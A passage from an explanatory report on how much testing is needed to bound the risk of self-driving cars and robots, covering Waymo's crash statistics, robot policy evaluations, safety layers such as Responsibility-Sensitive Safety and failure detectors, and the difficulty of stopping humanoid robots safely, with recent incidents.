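This affects how well a test result predicts performance in a customer's home. Suppose a developer tests a robot on 100 objects that are missing from its own recordings. Unknown to the developer, 90 of them are common in online pictures and 10 are rare. If the robot handles 88 percent of the common objects and 40 percent of the rare ones, its overall score is about 83 percent. In a workshop where half the objects are rare, it would succeed only 64 percent of the time. The developer couldn't have predicted the drop, having counted all 100 objects as equally new.

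A model may also learn from pictures what an object is without learning how to handle it. It could correctly identify a full glass of water and still tilt it too far, because a photograph doesn't show how much tilt makes the water spill. The part of the model that moves the arm can therefore lack training on an object that another part recognizes. A developer couldn't determine which objects the robot can handle safely even from a complete list of the pretraining images.

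## How much testing does it take to put a limit on risk?

A developer who can't predict which objects or streets will cause trouble can still run the machine many times and count the failures. If there are none, the failure rate is probably low but not necessarily zero, and the developer can use a short calculation to find how high it could still be.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot has the same unknown chance *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials don't affect one another. The chance of completing *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

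(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. For 50 clean trials it gives a limit of 6 percent, and the exact equation gives 5.8 percent. If the robot handles 200 objects a day, that limit allows almost 12 failures a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 50 trials can't show that. A limit of one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials.

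For cars, the calculation uses miles instead of trials. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, starts from a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. If a fleet drove that far without a death, we could be 95 percent confident that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

A single death during testing would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Showing that the fleet is safer than human drivers can take many more miles. If its true fatality rate were 20 percent lower than the human rate, it would typically have to drive more than 6 billion miles, with about 55 deaths, before the upper limit on its rate fell below the human rate.

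Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before a product went on sale, because the fleets of the time would have needed decades or even centuries to drive enough miles. Fleets are now much larger. Waymo reported driving over 4 million miles a week, a pace that would reach 275 million miles in about 16 months and 6 billion in about 29 years. But most of these miles are on a service already open to the public, so people are exposed to the risk before there is enough evidence to measure it.

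### When the conditions don't hold

The rule of three is valid only for a fixed system, in fixed conditions, with independent trials. Software updates change the system. If Waymo drove 16 million miles with one software release and nobody died, the rule would give an upper limit on that release's fatality rate of only about 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate.

Waymo therefore pools the miles from all its releases, arguing that smaller groups would have less statistical power and that researchers often pool data on other safety features, even across manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for measuring the fleet's record so far, but it can hide a new fault. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes for the last 10 million of 271 million miles, the pooled rate would rise by less than 4 percent. Miles driven with earlier software are still evidence about the new release,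 but how much they count depends on how similar the two versions are, which mileage doesn't measure.

How much testing is needed depends on the city. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles on the San Francisco streets its cars use and 1.95 on those in Phoenix, so a million miles in San Francisco without an injury crash is stronger evidence that its cars are safer than human drivers. In its September 2025 release notes, Waymo (2025) left Atlanta and Mountain View out of its comparisons because it had driven too few miles there. Atlanta had no reported crashes by then, but over so few miles that is only weak evidence of safety.

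Trials can also depend on one another. Suppose a developer tests a robot in ten arrangements of objects, five times each, and the result depends entirely on the arrangement. Fifty trials without a failure then count as only ten independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 5.8 to 26 percent. Cars running the same software can also fail in the same way, as when several Waymos drove into the same freeway closure.

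### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's data cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table gives rates per million miles. The crash counts are inferred from the differences Waymo published, and the 95 percent intervals use the exact Poisson method, as Waymo's do.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo rate (95% interval) | Human rate | Difference |
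|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.67 (0.58–0.78) | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.29 (0.23–0.37) | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.01 (0.002–0.032) | 0.21 | −95% |

The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault. Even at the top of its interval, Waymo's rate of serious crashes would be about 85 percent below the human benchmark, so luck is a poor explanation for the difference. The exact reduction is less certain, because one more serious crash would change it from 95 to 93 percent, and Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report. The rise from 92 percent, Waymo's figure at 170 million miles, is therefore weak evidence of improvement.

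The human benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56, and Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74 percent below it.

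The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo used insurance claims to test whether newer vehicles explain the difference. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models, so vehicle age explains little of the difference. Waymo has no comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, and it doesn't adjust the benchmark for time of day.

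Some outcomes still have too few miles behind them. Waymo says it can't yet draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. Its cars had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, against 13 expected, a difference that isn't statistically significant. Serious injuries are also hard to judge city by city. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes in three areas, meaning that it had none, but the rule of three gives very different limits for them:

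| Area | Miles driven | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Upper limit per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The result for Los Angeles is convincing. In Atlanta, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15 percent chance of recording no serious crashes over the same distance. Austin is borderline because its upper limit is just below the human rate in this calculation, but just above it with the two-sided interval that Waymo uses.

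None of these comparisons covers freeways, where Waymo says it has too few miles. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo engineering director, said higher speeds make collisions there more severe. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that Waymo has cited its crash reductions in earlier disputes over safety. Those reductions come from other roads, so they are of little use in judging the incidents that led to California's freeway ban.

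Outside commentators have mainly questioned how widely the results apply. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped. That matters little for a comparison on those roads, but it limits what one can infer from the data about a new city. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), Billy Riggs of the University of San Francisco says that automated vehicles remain safer than human drivers but often "can't understand context."

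Critics can also go wrong by counting crashes without considering miles driven. Accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, but the company had put more cars on the road and its crash rate per mile was falling.

### Comparing robot policies

Robots fail often enough that a few dozen trials can be informative, but researchers haven't always reported enough detail to interpret the results. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) complained in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* that papers commonly give a success rate with little or no information about the number of runs, the starting conditions or what counted as success.

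Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute set a higher standard for testing in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. A large behavior model is a robot policy trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The researchers pretrained one on about 1,700 hours of data, trained it further on individual tasks, and compared it with policies trained from scratch on one task each. The tests used pairs of robot arms, not humanoids.

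The team ran 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Each policy got 50 trials per real task. The evaluators didn't know which policy they were testing, the order was random, and a camera overlay helped them place objects in the same starting positions. These precautions reduced bias and helped satisfy the independence assumption. Other staff rechecked about 27 percent of the real trials and found a discrepancy of 2.3 percent in the success results.

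Even in a careful study, 50 trials leave a wide margin of error. A policy that succeeds 25 times could have a true success rate anywhere from 36 to 64 percent. Barreiros and colleagues warn that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. In their own study, the pretrained policies did better overall on five complex new tasks with real robots, but the difference in success rate was statistically significant on only two.

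Researchers can save trials by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. With an ordinary statistical test, repeatedly checking the results and stopping at a favorable moment produces too many false discoveries. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, avoid this with a running score *X* that starts at 1. After the new and old policies have each done a trial, with results *r*new and *r*old between 0 and 1, the researcher updates the score:

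*X* after = *X* before × (1 + ξ(*r*new − *r*old))

The researcher chooses ξ, a number from 0 to 1, before seeing the new results. If ξ is 0.5, *X* grows by half when only the new policy completes a trial and falls by half when only the old one does. When *X* reaches 20, which eight wins in a row are enough to achieve, the researcher stops and concludes that the new policy is better. If the new policy is not better, *X* doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5 percent, no matter how often the researcher checks.

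Snyder and colleagues reanalyzed the Toyota data with several tests of this kind. Three of the five complex real tasks remained undecided after 50 trials per policy when they counted only success and failure, but only one remained undecided when they gave partial credit for completed steps. Cutting an apple went from undecided after 50 trials to decided after 29. Across the five tasks, the best test of success and failure used 376 of the 500 planned real trials, and partial credit reduced that to 286.

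Partial credit doesn't reduce the testing needed to put a limit on rare injuries, because a score for coring an apple doesn't measure how often the knife comes near someone's hand. The results also apply only to the networks tested, because the intervals that Barreiros and colleagues report don't account for randomness in training.

Ranking many policies takes more trials because each pair is another chance to be wrong, and seven policies make 21 pairs. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 5,106 real-robot evaluations of seven policies from RoboArena. Its main method could not separate the top five, whose average progress scores ranged from 0.403 to 0.459 out of 1. RoboArena's own method ranked all seven, but the order changed as more data came in. In a comparison of four policies, RoboArena's method ranked one policy above another, while the new method found with 90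 percent confidence that the second was better.

### Can any approach reduce the testing?

Testing modules separately can save a great deal if a crash requires two of them to fail. Suppose a car has one detector that uses cameras and another that uses lidar, and it enters a closed lane only if both miss the closure. The chance of that is:

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera missed)

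If each detector misses one closure in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both detectors will miss the same closure about once in a million closures. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 3 million tests of the whole car without a miss to support that limit directly. Testing the detectors separately would take only about 3,000 tests each without a miss.

Suppose all the misses happen in fog. One closure in 100 is foggy, and each detector misses 10 percent of those. Each still misses one closure in 1,000 overall. But even if the misses are independent within the fog, both detectors miss the same closure at a rate of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate estimated from the separate tests. If both detectors always fail in the same patches of fog, they miss one closure in 1,000 together, and the second detector adds no protection. The separate tests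 would give the same results in all three cases.

A developer who knows about the shared cause can test for it directly. About 300 tests in fog without a joint failure would put an upper limit of 1 percent on how often both detectors fail together there. If 1 percent of closures are foggy and the detectors never fail together in clear air, the overall limit is one in 10,000. Reaching that limit by testing on an ordinary mix of closures would take about 30,000 tests. The logs of a modular stack can help engineers find such a cause, but the fog tests would not rule out joint failures in clear air from a cause nobody has thought of.

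Perception and planning usually form a chain, so a fault in either can cause a crash. The rate of crashes from such faults can't exceed the sum of the two modules' failure rates, whether or not their failures are independent. This doesn't reduce the testing needed, because showing that the car fails less than once in 100 million miles could require showing that each module fails less than once in 200 million. The sum also leaves out crashes in which both modules meet their specifications but work badly together.

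Simulation needs fewer trials to measure a known danger if the developer knows how often that danger occurs on the road. Waymo ran its software through simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These simulations provide evidence about deaths without waiting for them to happen, but they cover only crashes that people have already had, so they leave out fatal mistakes that only the software would make.

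Another shortcut is to measure frequent, less serious crashes and use them to estimate the death rate. This works only if the ratio of deaths to those crashes is known. Waymo's counts suggest that about 1.6 percent of its injury crashes were serious, compared with 5.7 percent in the human benchmark. Part of that gap may come from differences in reporting, but a developer can't assume the human ratio applies to a driverless fleet. Measuring the fleet's own ratio for deaths would require enough fatal crashes to estimate it.

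## Can a separate safety layer limit what a learned policy does?

A safety layer is a separate component that checks or overrides the action a policy proposes. It could make a failure rate much easier to bound. Suppose tests show that a policy proposes a dangerous action at most once in 10,000 miles, and that the layer lets through at most one dangerous proposal in 1,000. The car would then take a dangerous action at most once in 10 million miles. Showing this directly would require about 30 million miles without a dangerous action. But the calculation holds only if the dangerous proposals in the layer's tests resemble the ones it gets on the road.

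Engineers call a common version of this arrangement doer/checker/fallback. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) describes one for driverless cars on highways. The doer plans a path, and the fallback plans a safe stop. The checker compares both plans with its own model of the surroundings. A switch normally passes the doer's commands to the steering and brakes, but it changes to the fallback's if the checker finds the doer's path unsafe.

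Only the switch in this design is simple enough to verify completely. The monitor needs its own perception of the road, so Drago and colleagues treat it as a complex system that can approve a dangerous path or reject a good one. They also account for a single cause disabling two or all three of the complex parts at once.

### A following distance with a proof

A checker is easiest to build when a formula can describe the danger. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a set of such formulas at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems. They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. For one car following another, the minimum distance is:

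*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/(2*b*rear) − *w*²/(2*b*front)

Here *v* and *w* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during that time and must then brake at *b*rear or harder. The front car brakes no harder than *b*front. The first three terms give the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last gives the distance the front car covers.

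Take two cars at 20 meters per second (about 45 miles an hour), with a response time of 1 second and acceleration of 2 m/s² during the response. If the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s², then:

*d* = 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 meters

At that speed, the gap is 2.8 seconds long. Halving the response time would shorten it to 40.4 meters.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one starts with a gap longer than *d*, when the rear car's driving is unrestricted. Once the gap shrinks to *d*, the rear car must respond within ρ seconds and then brake until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A gap of *d* is just long enough for the rear car to stop in time, even if the front car brakes to a halt. The same argument applies the next time the gap gets too short. With several cars nearby, the car calculates a limit for each one and applies the strictest.

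A separate safety layer does not depend on how the developer trained the policy. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a switch that gives control to the proven braking response when the gap is too short and returns it to the main driving system once the gap is comfortably safe.

### What the proof assumes

The formula assumes that the front car brakes no harder than a set limit. If that car could stop instantly, the last term would be zero and the safe distance would be 81.5 meters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a very cautious value would keep traffic from flowing normally, and suggest that regulators choose the numbers. The rest of RSS also depends on how other road users behave. According to *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024), the proof requires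 every road user in the scenario to keep to certain constraints.

A car can therefore obey the rule and still crash. In one of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' examples, the car ahead swerves at the last moment and reveals a stopped vehicle. With the numbers above, the following car may be only about 60 meters from the stopped vehicle, when the safe distance is 81.5 meters. It has to brake or steer away if it can, but it may not have room. RSS aims to ensure only that a self-driving car never causes a crash.

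The formula also needs correct speeds and distances, and it gives no protection from a vehicle that the sensors miss. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose three independently built sensing systems. The car would treat a situation as dangerous if at least two of them detect danger. Suppose each system misses a danger at most once in 100,000 hours and raises false alarms at most as often. If their errors are independent, the combined system makes either mistake less than once in a billion hours. Developers could then test each system for around 100,000 hours instead of testing the combined system for a billion.

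A shared cause such as fog can make this calculation wrong, as it did for the two detectors in the previous section. If two systems fail together 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, the limit becomes one mistake in about 1.7 million hours.

### Guardrails on a planned path

GM's "compound AI" is an industrial version of the safety layer. A trained network turns sensor data into an internal representation, which other components use to produce a planned path and readable outputs such as a map and the tracks of nearby objects. Guardrails then check the path against physics, the drivable area and safety margins. Agarwal argues that an end-to-end system with only guardrails would still be hard to inspect, and that the readable outputs make it easier to trace a fault.

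The guardrails can use those same readable outputs, which could help them catch a path that runs through a detected cone. But if the shared network misses the cone, the planner and the guardrail may both treat the lane as open. GM may have independent checks that Agarwal doesn't describe. He gives no test results, so the public can't tell how often the guardrails step in or how often they should have.

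NVIDIA researchers took a more detailed look at which check might catch which fault. In *HySAFE-AI* (Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues, 2025), they analyzed a design for an end-to-end driving model and assigned a remedy to each kind of failure:

| Failure of the driving model | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Imaginary pedestrian or obstacle | Estimate how uncertain the network is |
| Wrong forecast of another vehicle's motion | Check that forecasts are consistent over time |
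| 90-degree turn at highway speed | Check the path against the laws of physics |
| Misunderstood command | Use a second trained network to compare path and command |
| No knowledge of new vehicles, such as e-scooters | Collect new data and update the model |

Only the physics check is a fixed rule like those in RSS. The second network can have its own blind spots, and the last remedy does nothing until the next update. Pitale and colleagues ranked the failures by multiplying scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. The scores come from expert judgment, so the analysis is more useful for planning checks than for showing that they work.

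### Slowing a robot near a person

For robots, a control barrier function does a similar job to the following-distance rule. The engineer defines a quantity *h* that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. If the robot's hand must stay 0.3 meters from a person, *h* is the distance between them minus 0.3. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*kh*

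The engineer chooses *k*, which sets how quickly the robot may approach the edge. If *k* is 2 per second and the person is still, the hand can approach at up to 2 meters per second from 1.3 meters away and at up to 1 meter per second from 0.8 meters. At 0.3 meters, it can't move any closer. Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one nearest to the policy's proposal. If the policy proposes 1.5 meters per second from 0.8 meters away, the filter reduces the speed to 1 meter per second and leaves any sideways motion unchanged.

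Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, consider such filters effective at preventing collisions, but point out that they require the danger to be defined in advance and an accurate model of how the robot moves. For example, a robot carrying an unexpected 3-kilogram load may slow down later than the filter calculates. If a person walks toward the robot, the filter also needs their speed, and there may be no safe command left. Even stopping can be unsafe for a walking robot, because it may fall.

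### Alarms learned from data

Many robot failures are hard to define with a formula. *SAFE* (2025) presents a detector that learns to recognize them from the internal signals of a vision-language-action model. Its developers ran robots on several tasks, labeled each run a success or a failure, and then trained a small network to turn the model's internal signals into a failure score at each step. Computing the score takes less than a millisecond.

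The alarm threshold comes from a statistical method called conformal prediction. The developer records the scores of successful runs that the detector did not train on, then sets a threshold for each moment of a run so that only a chosen share of such runs would cross it at any point. If that share is 10 percent, at most 10 percent of new successful runs should cause a false alarm. This guarantee holds only if the new runs come from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

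That condition often failed for tasks that were new to the detector, and false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of the five benchmarks. Detection also depended heavily on the setting. In one simulated benchmark, with the false-alarm rate set at 15 percent, the detector flagged about 40 percent of the failures after the first step. The researchers also measured how often a failed run scored higher than a successful one, as Gupta did, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. On this measure, the better-performing version of *SAFE* averaged 78.0 percent on new tasks in simulation. On a real robot arm, it scored 86.8 percent on familiar tasks and 64.2 percent on new ones.

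In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the detector after larger changes, such as clutter, new objects and different lighting. F1, one of their two measures, combines the share of failures the detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives F1 scores for two models on a real robot arm, averaged over nine alarm settings.

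| Detector | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

A detector that always predicts failure scores well here because the robots failed in more than half of the runs, though it would be useless in practice because the robot would never finish anything. Even so, a detector with any skill can score lower only if it misses some failures, so SAFE's results are a bad sign. SAFECAST adds runs with changed scenes and instructions to the data for training and for setting thresholds. This helped with both models, but for π0 the detector still scored below one that always predicts failure.

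False alarms become more of a problem as robots improve. If a robot fails in 10 of 1,000 runs, a detector that catches 80 percent of failures and gives false alarms in 10 percent of successful runs will raise 8 correct alarms and 99 false ones. Staff may soon start to ignore the detector.

The alarm also has to come before the accident. *FailureSpot* (2026) sets its threshold the same way but also measures how accurately the detector identifies the moment a failure begins. Neither approach solves the problem that labels record only whether the robot finished its task. Fan and colleagues found that many successful runs are unsafe. A detector that learns to treat such runs as normal may give no alarm when the robot knocks something over before finishing.

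### The argument for separate guardrails

Kim and colleagues argue that no single mechanism can make a robot safe. They distinguish safe motion, such as avoiding a collision, from safe decisions, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. Their third category is behavior that people nearby can predict and trust. A motion filter can't detect the danger of putting the toy on the stove, while a language model that can detect it may respond too slowly to prevent a collision.

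They therefore propose two gates that the policy can't bypass. The first checks the plan and can reject it or ask a person for clarification. The second checks each motor command. Both should be independent of the policy, with no shared parameters or training objective and as little shared data as possible.

In one of their examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child moves toward its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children might make the robot freeze with the pan still in its hand. In their design, the first gate lets the robot continue as long as the second gate can keep it farther from the child, for example 1 meter away instead of 0.3. With the barrier function above, a robot 1.3 meters from a child standing still would then be limited to 0.6 meters per second instead of 2.

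Other researchers would train the model itself to act safely. Kim and colleagues reply that training can make dangerous actions rarer but can't block one that the model still outputs. The evidence so far supports this reply. After Fan and colleagues trained π0.5 to prefer safe runs, about 9 percent of its runs on one group of tasks were still unsafe.

But that doesn't establish the title's claim that modular guardrails are necessary. This is a position paper without experiments. It makes a good case that each mechanism alone leaves gaps, but it doesn't measure how much of those gaps two gates would close.

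### Blind spots, needless braking and gestures

Independence is hard to achieve when the checker is also a foundation model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different companies can make the same mistakes because they share training data and design choices. They also acknowledge that a large model takes time to judge a plan. If it takes two seconds, a robot moving at half a meter per second travels a meter before the check is finished, unless the second gate slows the robot down.

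A checker can also cause crashes by braking for a hazard that isn't there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues identify this danger when a car is moving at high speed with another behind it, although they give no crash data. Suppose two cars are travelling 25 meters apart at 20 meters per second, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason. If the driver behind takes a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², they would need a gap of 28.3 meters to avoid a crash, so they hit the front car. If the front car brakes at only 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by at most 6 meters and the cars don't collide. Gentle braking is therefore safer when an alarm is doubtful, but it may be too weak if the hazard is real. Uber tried to deal with false alarms by pausing for one second before emergency braking, which used up time the car needed in Tempe.

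Rules about distance and speed don't account for what police are signaling. A checker with a fixed rule against crossing on red will stop a car that an officer is waving through, and one that measures only distances won't stop a car at a green light when an officer holds up a hand. RSS leaves this problem to perception, since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues include police activity in the information that the sensing system has to supply. A distance rule wouldn't necessarily have stopped the Waymo that tried to pass patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280, because it could have kept a safe distance from every one of them.

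A language model might recognize the gesture, but the models in Cui and colleagues' test accepted most of the subtly unsafe instructions. Developers would therefore have to measure how accurately a model judges safety before relying on it.

### What gets through

A safety layer should work best on failures it can measure as a distance, speed or force. The table applies this to each approach. Its entries are inferred from how the layers work, not from measured results.

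| Approach | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | Drift toward a car or lane edge | A car that stays stopped after the light turns green |
| Modular stack | A path through a detected object | An object missing from data that the checker also uses |
| Simulation | A joint pressed against its limit, or a turn too sharp for the tires | A slippery floor that neither the simulator nor the checker models |
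| Remote human control | An instruction to drive into a visible barricade | A wrong answer about a school bus's lights |
| Foundation-model pretraining | Excessive force or speed | A smooth, gentle movement of the wrong object |

The safety layer can hide the failures it prevents unless the developer records each override, as can a supervising driver or a remote agent. The developer can also use these records as training examples. Kim and colleagues suggest that the policy could learn to stop proposing actions that the gates reject.

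That training would change the calculation at the start of this section. In 10 million miles, the policy made 1,000 dangerous proposals, and the layer missed one. Suppose the policy learns to avoid 990 of the proposals that the layer caught. It now makes only ten, but the layer still misses one of them, so the car is no safer. A developer who multiplied the policy's new rate of dangerous proposals by the layer's old miss rate would predict one dangerous action in a billion miles, when the true rate was still one in 10 million.

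## Do the lessons from cars hold for humanoid robots?

The arguments about training data and testing mostly carry over from cars to humanoids, but the arguments about stopping safely don't. Most safety designs for cars, including the RSS following distance, depend on the car being able to stop, whereas a humanoid needs power and working control just to stand still.

### Stopping without falling

A standing robot stores energy simply because its weight is off the floor. The standard version of the H2, a full-size humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, is about 1.8 meters tall and weighs about 70 kilograms, according to HK01's *宇樹科技機械人大型奔現翻車！*. If its center of mass is 0.9 meters up, the stored energy is:

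*E* = *mgh* = 70 × 9.8 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules

When a standing humanoid falls, it releases nearly all of its potential energy. A car weighing 1,800 kilograms has the same amount of kinetic energy at a little under 2 miles an hour. At 45 miles an hour the car has almost 600 times as much, but its brakes can turn that energy into heat, whereas cutting power to a standing humanoid releases its energy in a fall. If the robot toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7.3 meters per second, or 16 miles an hour.

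The fall also starts quickly. In the same simple model, a robot that starts at rest, leaning 2 degrees, leans more than 17 degrees one second later.

A walking robot has to take a step in order to stop. In a standard simplified model of walking, where the center of mass moves at speed *v* and stays at height *h*, the robot can come to rest only if it puts a foot this far ahead of its center of mass:

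*d* = *v*√(*h*/*g*)

At 1 meter per second, with *h* at 0.9 meters, *d* is 0.30 meters. If a child is standing on that spot, the robot must step into the child, step somewhere else and keep moving, or fall. A filter that limits how fast a robot approaches a person must therefore also leave room for the last step.

A humanoid can reach a stable state by crouching or sitting down under control, but this takes time and needs the battery, motors and balance sensors to keep working. A robot with arms on a wide wheeled base could lose power without falling, though it couldn't climb stairs.

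### Two controllers with different training

Developers usually split a humanoid's control into layers. A slow model, often trained on teleoperated demonstrations, takes in camera images and an instruction and chooses an action, such as a new hand position or walking speed. A faster controller, usually trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, turns each action into joint commands while keeping the robot upright. Figure AI's Helix 02 applies the same principle with three layers.

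A person can also replace the upper layer. Today Headline's *China stages first-ever humanoid robot kickboxing match* describes a 2025 contest in which trainers controlled Unitree's G1 robots with joysticks. The robots had learned the movements in simulation from Unitree's recordings of professional kickboxers.

A request can look sensible to the upper layer and still exceed what the lower one trained for. Suppose the upper model has trained on hundreds of demonstrations of lifting parcels, all of them light, and it now requests the same lift for a 4-kilogram parcel. The camera image doesn't show the weight. If a 33-kilogram robot holds the parcel 0.4 meters in front of its own center of mass, the combined center of mass moves forward by:

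(4 × 0.4)/(33 + 4) ≈ 0.043 meters

That is 4.3 centimeters, and the foot may extend only 10 or 15 centimeters in front of the ankle. The 50-hertz G1 controller described earlier trained with up to 3 extra kilograms, but in the torso, where the weight pulls the robot forward much less. The controller might still cope with the parcel, but the developer can't know without testing the two layers together, which benchmarks with a fixed arm don't do.

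Demonstrations can hide this limit. The robot made every recorded lift using the balance controller it had at the time. If the developer discards attempts that ended in a fall, the upper model gets no examples of that controller's limits. Replacing the balance controller later could shift those limits without changing the upper model. Waymo had a similar problem when new predictions changed how its cars behaved around school buses.

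According to Lebanon24's *روبوت يستعرض مهاراته القتالية… فتُخلع ساقه أمام الجمهور!*, Unitree's chief executive, Wang Xingxing, said at a conference in October 2026 that a model's ability to generate advanced commands doesn't guarantee that the robot will carry them out accurately. The lower layer could partly address this problem by rejecting requests beyond its tested range and logging each rejection. For the parcel, the robot would first need to measure the weight, for example by lifting it a centimeter and checking the torque at its joints.

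The lower layer can also fail when the request is fine but the physical situation is new. In 2025 a Unitree H1 began thrashing during a demonstration while a safety cable held it by the head. Mediafax's *Un robot umanoid a devenit violent în timpul unei prezentări* reports the organizers' explanation that the software was designed to balance the robot while it moved freely, and reacted unpredictably to the cable. This is plausible because a controller that has never trained with a cable may respond to its pull as if the robot were falling, and each correction can tighten the cable further. But the organizers, who also said the situation was under control throughout, had a reason to reassure people.

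### A kick in Xinjiang and another in Shaoxing

In June 2026, a G1 kicked a boy in the stomach during a show at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang, China. The boy was not seriously hurt, but his mother complained that staff were slow to react, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, which cites Shanghai Daily. Mint's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public demo in China* describes the video, in which the robot performs a choreographed routine close to the crowd. It spins through a full turn with one leg out, hits the boy, stumbles, regains its balance and continues.

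The cause is unknown, and Unitree had not commented. It is also unclear whether anyone was controlling the robot remotely. Ta Nea's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) mentions remote control only in a general remark about powerful robots at parties, and a social media user quoted by NDTV assumes the robot was acting by itself.

If the robot was replaying a fixed routine, its software may have had no information about the boy, and only the distance between the robot and the crowd protected him. The robot's recovery after the kick suggests that its balance controller worked well. Better balance made the robot less likely to fall on someone, but it also let the robot continue its routine after hitting the boy.

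In September, a humanoid robot in a Shaoxing laboratory began a series of spinning kicks that narrowly missed an engineer's face. HuffPost Greece's *Κίνα* identifies it as a Unitree robot and says it knocked the engineer's phone several meters away. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Remote from Engineer's Hand During China Test* (2026) says researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed the robot, which was supposed to mimic human movements, and that it kicked away a remote control. Both could be partly right about who made the robot if the researchers were running their own software on Unitree's hardware. Neither report says this or gives a cause for the kicks, although ChinaTechNews says the robot seemed to malfunction.

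It matters whether the device was a phone or a remote control, because if it was a remote with a stop button, the engineer lost the means of stopping the robot just when he needed it. An emergency stop offers little protection if it works only when the operator is close enough for the robot to kick.

### A broken leg in Hangzhou

On October 22, 2026, a Unitree H2-X lost part of a leg while attempting a side flip on stage in Hangzhou, one day after the company introduced the model. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that Unitree had not commented publicly and did not reply to questions.

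Accounts disagree about what happened first. Lebanon24, citing the technology site TechNode, reports that the robot lost its balance on landing and fell on its side, which detached its lower right leg at the joint. HK01 reports that the leg broke under the impact and flew to the edge of the stage before the robot collapsed. The first account suggests a problem with balance control, while the second suggests a problem with the strength of the leg.

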